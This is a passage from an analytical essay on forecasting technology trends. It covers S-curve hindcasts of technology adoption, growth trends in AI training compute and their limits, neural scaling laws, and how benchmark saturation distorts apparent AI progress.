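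The essay suggests that an engineer could have calculated the last generation's limit and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. It names no one who made that forecast at the time, so this is an explanation made afterwards. There seems to be no out-of-sample test of stacked S-curves on airspeed. A forecaster who relied only on the earlier replacements would have had good reason to expect another.

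AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) shows that such stops are not rare. Across 11 performance records, it lists 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, many of them decades long. AI Impacts identified the periods and plateaus by eye. It chose the records as examples of progress stopping, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a typical technology stalls.

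The essay recommends Lindy's law to forecasters who know nothing about what drives a trend. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019, seven years before the essay, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The formula gives a probability without requiring a guess at the ceiling, but the essay does not test it on past technologies, and the answer depends on when the forecaster thinks the trend began.

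Burg and Ausubel fitted their six waves of chip density to the complete record up to 2013. The average gap of nine years between recent midpoints would put a seventh wave around 2017, but nobody seems to have tested such a forecast against later chips. Sood and colleagues tested only single curves and steps on semiconductor memory. Their memory data began in 2002, which left at most three years for fitting, and every model was wrong by an average factor of 1.9 to 2.4.

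Disk drives had a longer record and more accurate forecasts. For magnetic storage, the exponential and the logistic were both off by a factor of 1.38 on average, and Step And Wait by 1.30. Again, none of these models was used to predict a new generation of drives.

The business scholar Clayton Christensen examined successive generations of technology in a two-part study of the disk-drive industry. In the first part, he found that individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different points for different firms. Some firms got much more out of an old component technology than competitors that had already abandoned it. A plateau in one firm's data could therefore result from the firm's own forecast that the technology was nearly exhausted.

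*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) deals with changes in a disk drive's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. New firms had an advantage in these changes that they lacked in component technology. Christensen argues that the usual picture of one S-curve crossing the next is misleading for architectural changes, because a new architecture often succeeds first in a different market, where buyers value different qualities. A smaller drive could hold less data than the standard model and still be better for a portable computer. A forecaster who tracked only capacity would have judged the eventual successor inferior.

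Christensen's finding about components complicates any hindcast, although he did not test a forecasting model: firms that expect a plateau can cause one by ceasing to invest. Sood and colleagues mention the opposite effect for chips. Gordon Moore suggested in 2003 that his law had led semiconductor firms to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors. If he was right, the curve's later accuracy is partly a result of the industry using it as a target, and is weaker evidence that another technology would follow the same path without such a target.

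## Hindcasts of adoption: S-curves on technologies that have matured

S-curves should work best for forecasting adoption, because every product eventually runs out of new buyers. According to Tsai and colleagues, growth curves such as the logistic and the Gompertz are still among the most popular tools in technology forecasting. The popularity of these curves doesn't show which one to use, or whether any of them beats a simpler method.

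### Competitions between growth curves

In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Meade and Islam fitted 17 growth curves to 25 records of telephone ownership in 15 countries and scored the forecasts on the last 10 or 11 years. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), they sorted 29 models into three classes by how early growth peaks. (Young had published a similar comparison in 1993.) On simulated data, they found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the single best one, so they combined the forecasts of several models.

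Wagenvoort cites another Meade and Islam comparison of 22 formulas, which found that a curve's symmetry matters more than its exact form. A forecaster may therefore be able to tell whether growth is likely to peak early or late, but should not expect to identify a single best formula from the data.

### A minority of very bad forecasts

In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compared the S-curve with a version of ARIMA, a standard time-series model, that predicts each value from the previous value and the previous error. They used the monthly numbers of papers in 148 fields on the preprint server arXiv. For each field, they made one three-year forecast from the first third of the record and another from the first two-thirds. They break down the results by stage only for a small group of fields, which they had set aside to test a neural network.

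| Forecasts | S-curve, median error | ARIMA, median error | S-curve, mean error | ARIMA, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 148 fields, both stages | 36% | 38% | 985% | 50% |
| Test fields, first third of record | 43% | 52% | 5,876% | 60% |
| Test fields, first two-thirds | 23% | 27% | 35% | 50% |

The two methods did about equally well on a typical field, but a few S-curve forecasts were wildly wrong. An S-curve has to include a period of rapid growth. If the number of papers has been flat so far, the fitting program can start that growth at the very end of the data, where it barely affects the fit but ruins the forecast.

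Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over the S-curve. This is sensible for young fields, but the S-curve was slightly more accurate on both measures when two-thirds of the record was available. Monthly paper counts are also only a loose proxy for adoption, since nothing obvious limits how many papers researchers can write.

The neural network did best on the early forecasts, with a mean error of 43%. Unlike the other two methods, it was trained on many fields at once, but the training data included later years from the other fields, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

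### 120 mature technologies

Wagenvoort and colleagues also pool information across technologies, in what is probably the most thorough hindcast of S-curves so far. They collected 1,362 adoption records and first cut off any final decline, such as the disappearance of the telegram. They then dropped records that

- had fewer than ten observations, which left 958;
- had not reached 80% of their estimated ceiling, which left 668;
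- had fewer than five observations below 35% of the ceiling, which left 457;
- duplicated another record of the same technology, which left 155.

They removed another 34 after inspecting the data, and one more because it closely tracked another series. The remaining 120 series range from medieval monasteries and canals to tractors, kidney transplants and internet use. Only 42 are shares, such as the percentage of households with a dishwasher. The other 78 are absolute quantities, such as kilometres of railway, so their ceilings are not fixed at 100%.

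After rescaling, a Bertalanffy-Richards curve with b = 2/3 explains 93% of the variation in these records. This curve grows fastest at 46% of the ceiling. To check whether b differs between technologies, Wagenvoort and colleagues simulated records with b = 2/3 and estimated b from each one. The estimates varied about as much as those from the real records, so the apparent differences in shape may be mostly statistical error.

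### How the Bayesian forecast works

A Bayesian forecast begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before the forecaster looks at the particular technology. The data then update it:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for given values of the ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise. The posterior probability is therefore higher for values that both fit the data and were plausible beforehand.

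Wagenvoort and colleagues give every technology the same b and the same correlation between one year's noise and the next. Their priors for the growth rate and the noise level are loose, since even early data say a lot about both. The prior for the ceiling matters more. They divide each record by its latest value, so that the ceiling L becomes a multiple of present adoption, and assume that

L/Y − 1 follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 35

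The most likely ceiling is then 36 times present adoption, and 90% of the probability lies between about 13 and 167 times.

To make a forecast, a program draws 10,000 combinations of values from the posterior, each of which gives a curve. It shifts each curve to pass through the latest observation, then extends the curve forward. The median of the 10,000 paths is the point forecast, and their spread, with random noise added, gives the ranges.

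### How large the errors were

Each forecast origin is a share of the eventual ceiling rather than a date. At a 5% origin, for example, the program uses only the data up to the point where adoption reached 5% of that ceiling. Sixty-eight technologies had enough data for that test. The table shows the median error, as a factor, when actual adoption reached each later level.

| Curve | 10% of ceiling | 25% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
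|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertalanffy-Richards, b = 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Logistic | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Gompertz | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Wagenvoort and colleagues describe the forecasts as typically accurate to within a factor of two, but forecasts starting from 5% adoption are that accurate only for the nearest targets. Even so, an error of a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 is respectable when adoption still has to grow twentyfold and the forecast may extend decades ahead.

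Forecasts improve as more of the curve becomes visible. The next table gives the median log errors, averaged over all later targets and converted to a factor. The figures in brackets show whether the typical forecast was too high or too low.

| Origin | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 (7% low) | 2.9 (2% low) | 2.7 (47% low) |
| 10% | 2.1 (7% high) | 2.2 (22% high) | 1.9 (28% low) |
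| 25% | 1.8 (12% high) | 1.9 (16% high) | 1.5 (12% low) |
| 50% | 1.4 (35% high) | 1.6 (27% high) | 1.3 (13% high) |

The typical Gompertz forecast from a 5% origin was only about half the outcome, but from 10% onwards the Gompertz had the lowest average error. Wagenvoort and colleagues attribute this to its downward bias, which cancels other errors. That cannot explain the result at the 50% origin, where its forecasts were slightly too high and still the most accurate. The Gompertz looks like a poor choice early on but a reasonable one for later point forecasts.

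The Bass model's forecasts were much too low, and its ranges were poorly calibrated. Wagenvoort and colleagues set its growth to peak at 46% of the ceiling, so the timing of the peak does not explain the failure. But they did not adapt the priors to the Bass model, and they draw no strong conclusion about the model.

The competition included no exponential, so it does not directly show how much more accurate an S-curve is than an exponential. A calculation on a noise-free S-curve with b = 2/3 gives a rough idea. If a forecaster starts at 5% of the ceiling and extends the current growth rate, the forecast will be 28% too high when adoption reaches 25% of the ceiling, 2.2 times too high at 50%, and 18 times too high at 90%. Up to a quarter of the ceiling, the error from ignoring the slowdown is small compared with the errors in the tables.

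### Whether the ranges were wide enough

To check calibration, Wagenvoort and colleagues looked at where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the distributions are right, 30% of outcomes should fall below the 30th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile. From a 5% origin, the largest gap between the actual and expected shares was 30 percentage points for the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, 25 for the logistic and 60 for the Gompertz. Too many outcomes exceeded the upper limits.

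They therefore widened the ranges, stretching the upper side more than the lower. For example, at a 5% origin, an upper limit of three times the median becomes about eight times. This reduced the largest gaps to 14, 10 and 38 points. The adjustment also worked on technologies they hadn't used to estimate it, so it isn't just a fit to the test data.

By this measure, the logistic was at least as well calibrated as the Bertalanffy-Richards curve at three of the four origins. Wagenvoort and colleagues prefer the Bertalanffy-Richards curve because its point forecasts were better and because the widening it needed changed less when they added the discarded technologies. The case for switching from the logistic is modest.

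### What the test took from the future

The forecasts for each technology used only its early data, but Wagenvoort and colleagues chose the noise correlation, the form of the priors and the value of b after studying the complete records of all 120 technologies. The choice of b probably helped little, since values from 0.5 to 1 gave similar results. The results also changed little when they repeated the analysis with 34 of the 35 technologies they had removed in the last two steps restored.

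The 80% rule is a more serious limitation because it guarantees that every technology in the test eventually levelled off, which no forecaster could have known at the start. It also excludes technologies with the most growth still to come, so the upper limits may be too low for one that is still growing fast. The results show how well S-curves predict technologies that follow S-curves, but give little evidence of how often a new technology will follow one.

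The rule still includes technologies that stalled early, because the estimated ceiling is wherever growth stopped. Nuclear power counts as mature even though it levelled off at about 4.5% of the world's useful energy (what reaches people as heat, light or motion after losses). A forecast from 1974, before the major accidents, put nuclear output in 2024 at more than four times the actual figure, though the outcome was still within the forecast's 95% range.

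Gas and hydropower had the opposite problem, with output rising above even the widened ranges over the 30-year test. Their shares of the energy market changed little, but the market kept growing. When Wagenvoort and colleagues let the ceiling grow by 2% a year, the forecasts were close to the outcomes. They based that rate on the historical growth of energy demand and applied it to two technologies they expected it to suit, so the close match is more an explanation of the earlier misses than a test of the growing ceiling.

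### Why pooling helps

As the simulations showed, an ordinary fit to a single early record usually puts the ceiling too low and occasionally far too high. The pooled prior makes both mistakes less likely. A ceiling 20% above present adoption has about 1.5% of the prior density of the most likely ceiling, and one thousands of times higher has almost none. Strong evidence can still outweigh the prior. Forecasts made at 50% of the true ceiling were off by a factor of only 1.4 on average, even though the prior makes a ceiling of just twice the present level very unlikely.

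The posterior also keeps many possible ceilings in play, so the forecast range reflects an uncertainty that a single best fit hides.

Wagenvoort and colleagues varied the amount of pooling. Forecasts became less accurate with a vaguer prior for the ceiling, and more accurate with a prior tailored to the technology's stage of growth. When they estimated b and the noise correlation separately for each technology, point forecasts were about as good but the ranges were worse. This is fairly good evidence for pooling information across technologies, at least among those that all levelled off.

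Part of the success may be luck. When adoption is at 5% of its eventual ceiling, that ceiling is 20 times present adoption, but the prior's median is about 60 times. The estimated growth rates were typically about 25% too low. These errors push the forecast in opposite directions, which may help explain why it had so little bias overall. They might not cancel for a different kind of technology.

### The case of solar power

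The useful energy from solar panels grew by about 37% a year from 1975 through 2024, doubling every 2.2 years, with no sustained departure from an exponential. Wagenvoort notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels. Solar is the clearest example. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collected 1,837 scenarios for its Sixth Assessment Report, and in a typical scenario solar supplies 7.7 petawatt-hours (PWh) of useful energy a year in 2050. Solar already supplied 1.9 PWh in 2024, and at its past growth rate it would pass 7.7 PWh around 2029. The scenarios explore what different policies could achieve and are not strictly forecasts, but governments use them to plan.

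The S-curve method also underestimated solar, though less severely. In a hindcast from 2010, actual output stayed above the median forecast, in the upper part of the 95% range, and by 2024 it was only just inside the range.

Wagenvoort and colleagues estimate that solar is at between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual ceiling, with a median of 2.2%. This estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, which alone implies a median of 1.7% and a 90% range of 0.6% to 7.5%. Before widening, the range from the solar data is roughly 0.8% to 8%. Fifty years of growth therefore provide very little information about where solar will stop, as Wagenvoort and colleagues acknowledge. Wind power has begun to slow, so its data are more informative, and the researchers put wind at 12% to 63% of its ceiling.

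The assumed ceiling matters more over longer horizons. If the ceiling for solar capacity is 26 terawatts (TW), their model reaches 5.5 TW in 2030 and 24.2 TW in 2049. With a ceiling of 40 TW, it reaches the first level one year earlier, in 2029, and the second ten years earlier, in 2039.

Their median forecast for 2050 is about 80 PWh a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90% range of 13 to 470 PWh. A version that allows for growing energy demand has a median of about 60 PWh, largely because it needs a different prior for the ceiling. A plain exponential would pass 80 PWh around 2036 and reach about 7,800 PWh by 2050, nearly a hundred times present consumption. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, but the solar data do not show when.

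### From adoption to capability

Wagenvoort and colleagues suggest that forecasters could apply their method to any technology, including AI. The method suits AI adoption, such as the number of people or firms using it, better than AI capabilities, which aren't limited by the number of possible users.

Applied to a time horizon of 16 hours, the prior for the ceiling would put it between about 210 and 2,700 hours, or from five working weeks to a little over a working year. But that prior was tuned on records of tractors, vaccines and canals, and there is no reason to think it applies to AI. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so a ceiling of "36 times the present score" would be meaningless. Forecasting capabilities this way would require a prior from mature capability measures, and few of those exist.

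The shape of the curve may not apply to AI either. If AI progress slows because money, chips or ideas run short, the adoption data give no reason to expect it to follow a curve with b = 2/3.

Benchmark scores are more like adoption because the forecaster knows the maximum. In one of the backtests, Wagenvoort and colleagues gave the model each technology's true ceiling and used it to predict when adoption would reach half that level. Even so, with data up to 2.5% of the ceiling, the median prediction was 7.9 years too late. With data up to 10%, it was 1.6 years too late, but the 90% ranges contained only 45% of the actual dates. Widening the ranges raised that to 76%.

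## Training compute: the growth trend and scaling laws

Like cumulative production in Wright's law for costs, training compute is a measurable input that has grown fast and seems to drive the outcome. Forecasters extend its growth trend to estimate the size of future training runs. They also extend the relationship between compute and a model's prediction error to estimate how good the resulting models will be.

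### Estimates of the growth rate

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. The estimate came from 15 systems, from AlexNet, an image classifier, to programs that taught themselves board games, such as AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI counted operations from a model's published design where possible. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, usually 33%. It aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, an error that is small compared with the total rise of 300,000-fold. OpenAI thought the trend might continue for several more years, but warned that past growth could not show how long it would last.

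*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems. Their training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards. The paper fits a separate trend to the largest models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. That trend began about 100 times above the main one and doubled every 9.9 months. The paper also cites Lyzhov (2021), who argued that growth had stalled, noting that GPT-3 in 2020 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

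By May 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many estimates of training compute as in 2022, and it concluded that compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Its November 2026 figure for leading language models is still fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months.

### What each trend predicted for 2025

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which makes it the largest run in Epoch's summary of findings. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI. The table extends each earlier trend to July 2025.

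| Trend | Growth per year | Starting point | Forecast for July 2025, FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 11.5× | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 (1.6 × 10^23) | 2.7 × 10^31 | 55,000 times too high |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | 1.4× at most | GPT-3, 2020 (3 × 10^23) | 1.8 × 10^24 at most | At least 280 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models | 2.3× | Trend level in early 2022 (8 × 10^23) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 35 times too low |
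| Sevilla and colleagues, other models | 4.3× | The same | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 times too low |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 4–5× | Gemini Ultra, 2023 (5 × 10^25) | 4.5–6.5 × 10^26 | 10% too low to 30% too high |

All five forecasts are exponentials, so they differ only in growth rate and starting point. A "no change" forecast from AlphaGo Zero would have been about 3,100 times too low, but still closer than OpenAI's trend. OpenAI had about five years of data, and the forecast here extends the trend by almost eight more. As the cost hindcasts showed, most of the uncertainty in such a long forecast is about the trend itself.

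Epoch AI's forecast did well, but it extended only 19 months past its starting point. Epoch AI also ran a longer hindcast using data from before GPT-3, when training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year among all notable models and 6.9-fold among the largest. Projected from GPT-3, those rates gave between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which came almost three years later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the projection from the slower rate was too low by a factor of 2.6 and the one from the faster rate was too high by a factor of 3.3.

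### Start dates, outliers and "frontier" models

The choice of starting model can greatly change the estimated growth rate. Training compute grew 5.1-fold a year between AlexNet in 2012 and Grok 4, but the rate to Grok 4 is only 2.8-fold a year when measured from AlphaGo Zero and 4.3-fold when measured from GPT-3.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master cause much of this problem. AlphaGo Master used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, mostly to simulate games. Such outliers steepen the trend if they fall at the end of a record and flatten it if they fall near the start. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, training compute for the largest models since 2018 grew 4.2-fold a year excluding the two systems and 3.3-fold including them.

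The growth rate also depends on how a "frontier" model is defined. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest to date when it came out. Between 2010 and 2024 the compute used for these models grew 5.3-fold a year, against 4.1-fold for all notable models. For notable language models it grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, as they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields. After they caught up, around 2020, growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year. The exact cut-off matters less, because Epoch AI found similar growth rates for the top 5, 10 and 15 models.

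Epoch AI also compared functional forms. For frontier models, an exponential that switched to a slower rate around 2018 fitted better than a single exponential, and a hyperbola fitted worse. For all notable models, no alternative was reliably better than the single exponential. Epoch AI checked these fits by cross-validation, which guards against overfitting but usually holds out points from throughout the record, so it does not test how well a curve predicts later data.

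### Dating a slowdown from money, chips and power

Training compute cannot grow fivefold a year forever, and several researchers have tried to calculate when its growth must slow. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. If OpenAI's trend continued, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even after accounting for cheaper chips, and would reach $20 billion within about 3.5 to 4.5 years. That is roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. A government willing to spend 1% of American GDP could sustain the trend for five to six years, and a hardware breakthrough might extend that to ten.

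Carey presented these dates as upper limits, and growth slowed almost immediately. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made the rate unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, but compute kept growing about fivefold a year, so anyone who took their warning as a forecast of a plateau would have been badly wrong.

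Current growth puts similar pressure on budgets. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so spending that grows 3.5-fold a year buys 5.2 times as much compute each year, which is close to the growth rate of training compute.

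Longer training runs have also contributed to compute growth. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year. If runs stop getting longer at about nine months, around 2027, and nothing else changes, compute growth will fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could avoid this slowdown by using more chips at once.

The supply of chips sets a looser limit for now, because leading developers can take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it will reach about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, fourfold growth a year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion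 in 2027. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It expects progress to continue even after that point, because developers would still be adding chips and the chips would still be improving.

Compute spending is not clearly slowing yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But Epoch AI also reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

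Construction plans give a more direct view of the next year or two. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, the largest data centre would have the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. The largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million. This suggests a mild slowdown, but it is weak evidence about training runs because a developer can spread one run over several sites or use a site mostly to serve customers.

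Electricity is less likely to be the first limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts if current growth continues, and American construction can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. The report also estimates that chip production could support a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, while existing growth rates would require only 10,000 times. Reaching 10,000 times in seven years implies 3.7-fold growth a year. Fivefold annual growth would require 78,000 times, which is close to the 100,000 that chip production could support.

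### What a compute slowdown would do to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon, Y, as a function of "effective compute": training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, E:

Y = F(AC) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ

Here λ measures the returns to experiments and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After an adjustment period, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

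growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant and F a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log time horizon within each group of results, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive. They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those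 projections, a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

The steady growth of both series only weakly supports the model, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over time look like they follow a power law in each other, as with Moore's and Wright's laws. The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress, so it rules out AI systems speeding up AI research through their own work. Later data count against strict proportionality. The horizon doubled about every seven months during the study period, but has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. For the model to hold, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about fifteenfold a year, and no estimate shows growth near that rate.

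### Loss as a power law in compute

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), take the probability p that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in compute, model size and amount of data, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Later work usually adds a constant:

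L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

In this formula, E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Only the reducible part, L − E, forms a straight line on a log-log plot.

Leaving out E, the irreducible loss, hardly affects a short extrapolation but makes a long one badly wrong. Suppose E is 1.7, the present loss is 2.0 and b is 0.15, so that ten times as much compute removes 29% of the reducible loss and lowers the total loss to 1.91. A power law without E, drawn through these two points, predicts a loss of 1.60 at 100,000 times the present compute, which is below E and well below the correct value of 1.75.

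E, like the ceiling of an S-curve, is hard to estimate from early data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated it at 1.69 from more than 400 training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of those data and got 1.82.

### Small runs that predicted large ones

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted the formula with an irreducible term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. At fivefold annual growth, training compute would take almost six years to increase ten-thousandfold, and the table above shows how far off compute forecasts over such a period can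 be.

The conditions were favourable for forecasting because OpenAI controlled the data, the design and the training method, and kept them consistent across the runs. It also chose to publish the result, and developers have less reason to publish forecasts that fail.

Scaling laws can mislead when the smaller runs differ from the larger one in some important way. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws that held well over a huge range, and concluded that developers should use most additional compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. This turned out to be poor advice. Hoffmann and colleagues adjusted the training schedule to the length of each run and found that model size and data should grow equally fast. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text with about the same compute,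 and it did better than Gopher on most tasks.

Meta also used scaling laws to choose a model's size, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. From training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, Meta estimated that a model with 402 billion parameters would suit a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and it trained one with 405 billion.

### Broken power laws

Some scaling curves change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break it is

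y = a + bx^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is compute or another input, and a is the irreducible error. The reducible error falls with exponent c₀ well before the break at d and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well after it. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is.

Caballero and colleagues fitted a broken power law and four simpler formulas to the smaller-scale points in a collection of published results, then scored them on the larger-scale points. The broken power law extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. Because the scoring used points held out from the fitting, these results show that the additional parameters can do more than fit noise.

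The formula works best when the break has already begun to affect the data. If the break is sharp and comes after the last observation, the data contain almost no information about d or c₁. Stacked logistics have the same weakness.

### From smooth loss to uneven performance

Accurate forecasts of loss don't translate directly into forecasts of what a model can do, because steady improvement in predicting tokens can look like a sudden gain on a task. Suppose a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with the same independent probability. As that probability rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%.

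*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that all-or-nothing scoring of this kind explains many apparent jumps in ability. The jumps often disappear under a measure that gives partial credit. But the sudden gain is real for someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so the same small drop could come from slightly better guesses about common words or from much better mathematics. And developers can improve a model at useful tasks after pretraining, the stage that scaling laws for loss describe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tasks, such as coding and search. A forecast based on training compute alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

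### Reinforcement learning and inference

Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%. They therefore used an S-curve in the logarithm of compute:

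R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/[1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. The curve was fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours and predicted the second half well. That is only a twofold extrapolation, far shorter than GPT-4's, and the run was already well along its curve. Training recipes differed in their ceilings, and some that looked better early ended up worse, so choosing a recipe from a short trial can be a mistake.

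Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, a stage known as inference. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that the accuracy of its o1 model on a mathematics competition rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of this compute. The trend has to flatten before accuracy reaches 100%, and each equal gain requires several times as much compute as the last.

Developers have to divide their chips between training and inference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025. Training runs could therefore grow more slowly than a developer's total compute, even without a shortage of money or power. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, data on closed frontier models have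 been limited since early 2025.

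## Benchmarks with a maximum score, and how saturation distorts the trend

Outsiders mostly judge new AI models by benchmark scores because they know little about how much compute developers use. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the trend flattens near that limit even when the underlying ability improves at a steady rate.

### Steady progress that looks like a takeoff and a stall

Researchers often model a test score as a logistic function of ability:

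score = σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the model's ability relative to the level at which it would score 50%. Solving for x gives the logit, or log odds, ln[score/(1 − score)]. This is the Fisher-Pry transform with the ceiling set at 100%.

If ability rises by exactly 2.2 logits a year from −4.4, the yearly scores are 1.2%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 98.8%. The gains are about 9, 40, 40 and 9 points, so AI progress seems to take off and then stall, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

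Curves fitted directly to such scores soon give impossible forecasts. If a score rises from 10% to 50% in a year, an exponential through those points predicts 250% a year later, and even a straight line through 50% and 90% predicts 130%. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* finds this mistake in several published charts. One chart shows an exponential fitted to scores on GDPval, which compares AI work with that of human experts. The curve was at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% in late April.

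The essay is right that an S-curve suits these scores better, but as the example shows, its conclusion that AI progress is therefore slowing doesn't follow.

### Faulty questions and lucky guesses

On a perfect test, taking logits of the scores recovers the steady rise of 2.2 a year. If 7% of the questions have wrong answer keys, even a flawless model scores only 93%, and the last four scores become 9.3%, 46.5%, 83.7% and 91.9%. Their logits rise by 2.1, 1.8 and 0.8, which looks like a slowdown.

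Guessing distorts scores at the low end too. On a four-option test, random guessing scores about 25%, which hides most early progress. The table gives the yearly rise in logits for the same steady progress on four versions of the test.

| Test | Year 0 to 1 | Year 1 to 2 | Year 2 to 3 | Year 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Scores capped at 93% | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
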